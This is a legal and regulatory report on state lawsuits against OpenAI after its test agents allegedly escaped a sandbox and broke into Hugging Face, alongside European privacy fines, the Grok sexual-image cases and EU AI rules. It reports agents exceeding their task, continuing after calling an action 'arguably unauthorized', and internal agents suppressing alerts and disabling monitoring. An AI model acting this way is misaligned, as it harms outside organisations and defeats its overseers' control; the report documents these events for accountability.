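Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they suggested that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that the records included any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself".

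The letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing, but a company that destroys evidence after such a notice risks penalties in a later lawsuit. Florida, which signed the letter, was already suing OpenAI. Five other signatories (Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) sued in October.

California didn't sign, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation. Politico reported it in early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A year earlier, Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The state might also be able to enforce that agreement if the committee neglected these reviews.

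On 29 September, a public interest law nonprofit filed the first known lawsuit over the break-in. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

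OpenAI will probably question the nonprofit's right to sue, because the agents did not attack it. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spends resources responding to a business practice that threatens its existing mission, but the cost of suing doesn't count. An attorney general doesn't have to have lost anything, so California's case avoids this problem.

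The eight state suits of 14 October mainly concern ChatGPT's safety for children and other users, but they also raise the danger of agents committing computer crimes. Only Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. That count could matter even if Iowa loses its claims about ChatGPT, because it concerns what OpenAI does before releasing a product.

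### California's case

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, its business arm OpenAI Group, and up to 100 defendants the state has yet to identify. Unlike Florida, California did not name Sam Altman. The complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law.

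Bonta argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. He alleges that the company knew its models could take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task, removed their protections to test them, and put them in an environment they could escape. It then allegedly missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure tests and robust monitoring while breaking its own policies.

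California also alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and made about 17,000 edits to a German website called DseWiki, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The state says they also took data from Australian government websites and reached some organisations' employee records, including names and birth dates, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). In late July OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" involving accounts on other services, and Stanciuc reports that it has since warned dozens of organisations.

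The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI did say this, it will struggle to present the July break-in as a freak accident. It is hard to judge how serious these incidents were from the number alone, because "lost control" could describe an agent that posted a harmless file or one that took over a server. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents.

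Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, through the exchange of evidence before trial.

#### What the state wants

California wants an injunction, civil penalties, and the return of money people lost because of OpenAI's practices, according to Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices.

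Each defendant faces a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as separate violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted every one of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, each would owe $44 million. A court might instead count misleading statements, or the people who received them. The injunction could cost OpenAI far more than $200,000, because it might slow the testing and training of every new model.

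Hugging Face may recover nothing from the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to return money it took from people, but it can't award damages for other losses. Hugging Face's losses were what it spent investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems, and none of that money went to OpenAI.

#### The public nuisance claim

California's nuisance claim is stronger than Florida's in one way, because the owners of the affected websites did not choose to take part in OpenAI's tests, whereas Florida's claim concerns a product that people choose to use. California courts have also applied nuisance law to companies that knew of a danger. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order for three companies to pay for dealing with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use despite knowing it was hazardous.

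The state must still show an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the public as a whole. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet could be next. OpenAI can also argue that the danger has passed, since it deactivated the experimental model and strengthened its safeguards. But Boone reports that in early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure helps California show that the problem outlasted the July test.

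#### OpenAI's reply

In an email quoted by Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California seems to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent review, the notices to affected organisations and the company's new safeguards.

The point about other labs is a weak defense against the deception claim, because a company must tell the truth about its own tests whatever its competitors do. It could help OpenAI on the question of reasonable care, as evidence of industry practice did in *Walters*. But if competitors run similar tests with better containment, the comparison would hurt OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do. By July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped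 Past California's AI Law*. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had told the model to break out, although the model went further than asked.

A week after filing, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court response from OpenAI was public by 6 December.

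### Why the chatbot defences fit poorly

A business owner sued OpenAI over legal guidance from ChatGPT. Law professor Robin Feldman placed the case in a wave of suits that blame AI for harm that followed a user's conversation with a model, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. The July attack involved no outside user. OpenAI chose the task, ran the models and supplied the computing power, so it can't blame a deployer or a customer who ignored a warning or bypassed a safeguard.

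The First Amendment is also a weak defence to the break-in itself. A command that extracts a password from someone else's server is conduct, even though a language model wrote it, whereas a chatbot's answer communicates something to a reader. Section 230 is an equally weak defence, because California isn't trying to treat OpenAI as the publisher of another person's words.

OpenAI could still raise a free speech defense to the deception claim, which concerns what it wrote about its safety practices. It might argue that its research posts contribute to public debate and are not advertising. Nike made a similar argument when an activist challenged its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's highest court held that the statements were commercial speech, which receives less protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business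 to promote sales.

Causation is easier to prove here than in the suicide cases. Hugging Face has a log of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI accepts that its models were responsible. The companies could still dispute fault. Hugging Face closed weaknesses in its own systems after the attack, so OpenAI might argue that better security would have reduced the damage.

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would face another obstacle, because California courts usually don't award damages for carelessness that causes financial loss without injury or property damage. In 2019 the state's highest court applied this rule to businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents broke into its servers, but a court would have to decide whether that counts as property damage.

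### Whether a company can intend what its model did

If an OpenAI employee had deliberately broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the law. But KQED had asked him to imagine an intentional attack, and intent is missing here.

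The act's main hacking offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without permission, but they do not always require intent to cause damage. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, even though he had not meant to disable them. OpenAI's position is better than his because it told its models to hack a test target, which it was entitled to do, and nothing public suggests that any employee wanted them to enter Hugging Face.

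Prosecutors might look for intent in the models' reasoning. OpenAI published a passage in which an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. A similar note from an employee would be strong evidence against the company, because a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work partly for the company's benefit. But a model is neither an employee nor a legal person. The word "agent" is misleading here because in law it means a person who acts on someone else's behalf, while the agents in this case are programs.

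The other possibility is to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. Staff who let a test continue after learning that agents had reached the internet may have been careless or even reckless, but that is not the same as intending a break-in at a particular company, unless someone realised that one was under way and let it continue. Public accounts contain no evidence that anyone did.

Victims can also sue under the act if they meet certain conditions, such as losing at least $5,000 in a year. But Congress expressly excluded civil claims over the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face would struggle to sue under the act over a badly trained model. California's computer crime law lets victims recover the cost of investigating an intrusion, but it generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

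Civil claims are more promising because a company can owe money for harm it did not intend. Negligence fits the facts well because OpenAI created the risk, had several warnings and could have stopped the test. A plaintiff could also make the more ambitious argument that testing hacking models is an unusually dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which a company must pay even if it was careful. Courts rarely extend that rule to new activities, but one reason to apply it is that reasonable care cannot remove the danger. OpenAI's reply that every major lab faces the same challenge could therefore help the plaintiff.

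### Why the state's frontier AI law did not apply

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report need not be public.

According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the attack because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason is strong because the law, as enacted, generally requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident for the harm to count as catastrophic. The law specifically mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but Hugging Face reported nothing close to damage on that scale.

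The second reason is more debatable. The exclusion belongs to a separate category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke that behaviour, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. The state would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk. The agents OpenAI disclosed in October, which could disable monitoring, might fit this category better than the Hugging Face attack does.

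Even if the reporting duty had applied, it would have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The duty could have mattered more for the other losses of control. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but expects more work to be needed as AI develops.

Bonta is instead using the Unfair Competition Law, which is older and broader. In his 2025 guidance on AI, he stressed that this law covers "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms" of misconduct as well as familiar fraud, according to Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025). OpenAI could object that the legislature has already decided which AI incidents matter. That objection will probably fail, because California courts block an unfair competition claim only when another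 law forbids the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and a law doesn't permit a break-in just by not requiring the company to report it.

### Hugging Face's own position

Public accounts of the dispute mention no lawsuit by Hugging Face or settlement with OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible. Five days later its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published. OpenAI has since contributed to Hugging Face's review of the attack and given it access to models for defending its systems.

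The two companies may have agreed on compensation privately, or Hugging Face may value cooperating with OpenAI more than recovering its costs. It still has time to sue, since a federal hacking claim has a two-year deadline and California generally allows three years for damage to property. Bonta's case on behalf of the state concerns the risk to everyone else with a computer on the internet, and he can pursue it without Hugging Face's support.

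## Regulators outside the United States and the Grok image cases

Regulators in Europe and Asia have acted against AI developers without waiting for an injured person to sue, but few of their penalties have lasted. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The authority's 5 million euro fine on the maker of the companion chatbot Replika still appears to stand. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people in late 2025 and January 2026, authorities around the world opened investigations or blocked the service. By 6 December 2026, no fine over the images had become public, and the European Union's AI Act had not led to a penalty on any model developer.

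### Italy's measures against OpenAI and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. In April, it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made several changes, such as giving people a way to have false statements about them corrected or erased. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of that month.

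The Garante adopted its fine of 15 million euros on 2 November 2024 and announced it in December. According to the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to it and had not shown that it had a legal basis for using personal data before it started training its models. The Garante also alleged that OpenAI's privacy policy told people too little, that OpenAI had no age checks, and that it had not run an information campaign the Garante had demanded in 2023. In addition to the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

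These breaches mostly concern how OpenAI handled data, and none depends on ChatGPT having given a wrong answer. The missing age check is the most closely related to the chatbot's output, because the Garante feared that children would receive unsuitable replies. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period.

Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had lost the power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company whose data processing affects people in several EU countries normally answers to one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. It later set up an Irish subsidiary, which Ireland's regulator formally recognised on 15 February 2024. The Garante had started its formal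 case by then, but it did not reach a decision until more than eight months later.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. Colla found no legal basis for this split. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original one has made a final decision. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine each breach in detail before deciding which authority had jurisdiction. Other national regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

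Colla did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, so it is unknown whether she would have found the training of ChatGPT lawful. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* says that the ruling turned almost entirely on one procedural point. This is more accurate than the claim in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. OpenAI owes nothing under the annulled decision, and the court released the company's guarantee for the full amount. The Garante can appeal only to Italy's highest court, and no public report describes an appeal.

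The reasoning gives a foreign developer under investigation an incentive to open an EU office before the regulator decides. It also allows Ireland to examine the same conduct, though no Irish decision against OpenAI is public.

In February 2023 the Garante barred Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, from processing Italian users' data, citing replies unsuitable for children and risks to emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros after finding that the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. The danger resembles the one in *Garcia*, but the Garante did not have to prove that Replika had injured a particular child.

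Luka's fine seems to remain due, since no public report describes a successful appeal. The argument that worked for OpenAI would probably not help Luka, which had no recognised EU base when the Garante fined it. On Colla's reasoning, opening one after the final decision would be too late. The Cross-Border Data Forum's subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", therefore leaves out an important fine.

### What data protection law can do about a false answer

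In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb helped him complain to Norway's data protection authority.

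Holmen relies on the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. Unlike in a defamation suit, he does not have to pay for a trial or prove that another person read the answer and believed it. The lack of such proof was a serious weakness in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI. Noyb also argues that a general warning about mistakes cannot make a false accusation lawful.

The GDPR requires a company to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal data is accurate for the purpose for which the company uses it. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to compose plausible text, and that users know this. That argument is hard to accept when a user asks a factual question and gets a factual-sounding reply, but it is stronger when the user has asked for fiction.

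Correcting the error is also difficult because a language model has no database entry for Holmen that OpenAI could change. OpenAI can filter answers about a name, but this may also suppress true statements about that person and others with the same name. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after it gained web search, but noyb argues that the model may still contain the false association. Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, while the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model.

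Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, so the dispute over jurisdiction also matters for Holmen's complaint. Noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary does not make the relevant decisions. Colla, however, treated that subsidiary as OpenAI's single European establishment in her judgment. No decision on Holmen's complaint is public. By contrast, the campaign group Campact obtained its Hamburg injunction against xAI under ordinary rules on false statements.

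Even if Holmen wins, the law will be only a partial remedy. A regulator can order changes or impose a fine, but a victim who wants compensation usually has to go to court and prove some damage. More importantly, the accuracy rule covers only information about identifiable people. It would not apply to the campus that a chatbot invented in the Hangzhou case, or to advice to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. A conversation that encourages a user to commit suicide contains personal data, but the harm does not come from a false statement about anyone.

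Regulators can still act against some unsafe answers indirectly, as Italy did by demanding age checks. They can also negotiate, as Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did when it obtained changes to data practices from ten AI developers (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's Richard Nevinson warned that for AI agents "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

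### The Grok images

Grok is a standalone chatbot and an account on X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the edited image publicly, often beneath the victim's own picture.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the true number could be lower, and some of the images might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

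On 9 January 2026 X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, so it was charging for the feature people were abusing. The following week X said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and promised to block such requests wherever they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in late January still got sexualised images from most of their requests, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

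#### Britain

The communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is investigating the platform X rather than the developer xAI because of how Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

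Whether the Act covers an image can therefore depend on where a user made it. The Act covers images that Grok posts on X because other users can see them. If someone makes the same image privately in the standalone Grok app, without a web search, the Act applies only if the image is pornographic, and the main duty is then to prevent children from accessing it. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images.

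This gap also affects chatbots other than Grok. Peart and colleagues note that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Act's narrow definitions. The Act would also usually not cover a private conversation with a chatbot about suicide, like those in the American lawsuits. If Parliament closes the gap, providers would have to reduce the risk of their chatbots promoting suicide or serious self-harm.

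Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information. In February and March 2026 it planned to test X and Grok with accounts and devices run by its own researchers, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Its staff had found that accounts with no age verification could sometimes open pornography behind X's age gate, a fault that had little to do with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect children, without reaching a decision.

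Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Before imposing a fine, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond. Ofcom had made no findings on the illegal images by its October update, and it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

The ICO opened its own investigation on 3 February, and this one includes xAI. A photograph of a real person is personal data whether or not anyone shares the altered version, so the ICO can ask how xAI built Grok and why it lacked safeguards. Since 6 February, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime in Britain, under a law aimed at the person who types the request.

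Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing xAI in the High Court over sexualised images, according to *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court may have to decide whether xAI is liable for pictures that its users asked for. No judgment is public.

#### The European Union

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify, assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Based on the legal and technical links between the two, she argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. In one of the reports, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

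With this approach, the Commission does not need to prove that X created any image, because it can compare X's reports with what the law required. X's best answer is that it had no duty to report on another company's chatbot, but that is hard to maintain when Grok's account publishes its pictures directly on X. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If true, this would help to show that X and xAI did too little, though what the team could do matters more than its size.

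The investigation had produced no public outcome by early December. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. X received a fine of 120 million euros under the same law in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is asking an EU court to annul that fine, with the support of the US government. The fine followed a two-year investigation, so a decision on Grok may also be slow. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises X under the GDPR, opened a separate inquiry in February.

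#### France and the Netherlands

Paris prosecutors are investigating X for possible crimes. They had already opened the investigation by 2025, and they extended it to posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust and later to the sexual images. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing images of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. They also summoned Musk to a voluntary interview.

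According to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites, the prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. If they proved this, they would show the human intent that seems to be missing in the Hugging Face case. No conviction has been made public so far.

A Dutch civil court acted faster. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, asked for an urgent order, and on 26 March the Amsterdam District Court told xAI to stop Grok from generating images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent. Offlimits had shown that it could still produce such an image shortly before the hearing, which undermined the companies' claim to have solved the problem. The order is interim and carries a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day xAI disobeys it.

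#### Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did the same within a week. All three restored access by early February, after X or xAI promised better safeguards. India gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing, and X responded by blocking about 3,500 posts and deleting about 600 accounts.

Blocking a service puts pressure on a company quickly because the company loses users at once. It also cuts off everyone using the service lawfully, and it produces no judgment that a court elsewhere could follow. European regulators have to establish a breach first, which is fairer to the company but of little immediate help to someone whose picture is spreading. X announced its main restrictions in mid-January, when several governments were threatening it, so it is impossible to credit the changes to any one of them.

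#### The United States

Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The letter demanded that the company stop creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent, but only a court could have enforced it. Later that month 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI with similar demands. No US penalty over the images has been made public.

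US federal law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty. The Act helps victims limit the damage, but it does not directly require developers to stop their models from making the images.

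The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised pictures of her. She claims, among other things, that Grok is an unreasonably dangerous product. xAI sued her in Texas in response, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the dispute there. Other women filed a proposed class action in California, also in January.

Vergnolle cites a court filing alleging that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails", and a September accusation that xAI had trained its model on child sexual abuse material. The guardrails claim would be easier to test because other companies' image tools refuse many such requests, so plaintiffs can point to an existing safer design. Section 230 may offer xAI little protection because Grok made the altered pictures, even though users supplied the photographs.

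### Measures that regulators and courts completed

The table covers final and temporary measures taken outside the United States against chatbot developers, under data protection law or over the Grok images. It leaves out open investigations.

| Date | Authority | Company | Legal basis | Sum or order | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Garante, Italy | Luka (Replika) | GDPR | Temporary ban on processing Italian users' data | None public |
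| March 2023 | Garante, Italy | OpenAI | GDPR | Temporary ban on processing data of people in Italy | None; the Garante suspended the ban in April 2023 |
| July 2023 | Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea | OpenAI | Korean privacy law | 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for late notice of the March 2023 leak | None public |
| November 2024 | Garante, Italy | OpenAI | GDPR | 15 million euros and an information campaign | Annulled in March 2026; nothing due |
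| April 2025 | Garante, Italy | Luka (Replika) | GDPR | 5 million euros | None public; apparently still due |
| January 2026 | Governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | xAI and X | National communications and internet rules | Temporary blocks on Grok | None public; all three restored access |
| March 2026 | Amsterdam District Court | xAI and X | Dutch civil law and the GDPR | Interim order against undressing people, with daily penalties | None public |

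Korea and Italy penalized the same incident very differently. It affected 687 users in Korea, which fined the company only for reporting it late. Italy's penalty also covered complaints about training, transparency and children.

### Enforcement of the AI Act

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban applies to companies that sell a system for this purpose and to those that sell one without reasonable safety measures against it, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains.

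That second part would have suited the Grok case well because it applies directly to the developer, whether or not anyone shares the image. But the Commission cannot apply the ban to images that Grok made eleven months before it took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best approach when the EU has yet to enforce its existing ones. Her criticism is fair for images posted on X, but the Digital Services Act gives the Commission much less control over a standalone app.

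Separate rules cover developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. These developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against misuse and theft, and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

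The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer additional questions about risk. A developer that gives false or incomplete answers can be fined for that alone.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The inquiry was not yet a formal proceeding on 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal probes into attacks on Hugging Face and three other firms could open as early as that month. Regulators have therefore questioned model developers under the AI Act but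 have not penalised any.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI can point out that it never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for the agents to leave their laboratory.

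The Commission has a better argument if any of the agents ran on versions of models that OpenAI already sold in Europe. A developer must manage the risks of such a model throughout its life, and a version with weaker safeguards is arguably still the same model. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act will not cover some of developers' riskiest work, since they test dangerous abilities before release.

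### The new product liability rules

A new EU product liability directive will make it easier for some injured people to claim compensation. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after that date, so no court had used them by 6 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

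The new directive expressly includes software, and its explanatory text names AI systems. European courts will therefore avoid the dispute in *Garcia* about whether an app counts as a product. The directive does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

As with strict product liability in the United States, a claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider its ability to keep learning after release and the needs of its likely users. Missing age checks could therefore matter for a chatbot popular with teenagers. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety.

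Two provisions help claimants prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. Hilbert proposes a broader presumption for American courts.

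A company that builds a model into its own product can be liable along with the developer that supplied the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability, so a warning in the user agreement will not be enough by itself to avoid it.

It is less clear whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended covering sore joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the information was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. The new directive likewise does not treat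 information as a product.

A chatbot differs from the newspaper that developers will want to compare it to, because its software generates the answer, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink had no effect on the column's content. A court could therefore call the software's tendency to invent doses a defect, even if it accepts that the sentence containing the dose is only information. The EU's highest court will probably have to settle this, as it did for newspapers.

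The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of private data. A damaged reputation or a purely financial loss is not enough. Adam Raine's parents could bring a claim like theirs under these rules if it arose in Europe from a new product. Holmen could not use the rules for the accusation alone, and a woman whom Grok had undressed in an image would need a diagnosis of psychological harm.

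The Commission had planned to help such people with a second law, the AI liability directive, which it proposed in 2022. The directive covered claims based on fault, including claims for harms outside the product rules. It would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in certain cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, though claimants would still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with these claims must therefore rely on each country's ordinary law, and the rules on fault and evidence differ between countries.

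## Studies of cases and of how jurors assign blame

No public source gives a reliable total of lawsuits over language models' outputs, or a breakdown by harm, defendant and outcome. In October 2026, Hilbert said only that "dozens" of suits linked suicide or psychotic breakdown to AI, and warned that any reported figure for AI harms is a minimum because no system tracks them. The largest group of known size is the San Francisco proceeding against OpenAI, which had 33 suits at the start of December.

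### Why counts differ

People might count the San Francisco proceeding as one case or count each complaint in it separately. The Soelberg deaths led to two lawsuits, so a list of incidents would also differ from a list of lawsuits.

Lists also differ in what they count as AI. Of the four landmark cases in Hilbert's article, one (*Garcia*) concerns a chatbot, two concern social media, and one concerns hiring software. Many lists of AI lawsuits also include copyright disputes. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm whether or not anyone sued, so their totals are a poor measure of legal consequences.

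### Cases that never become visible

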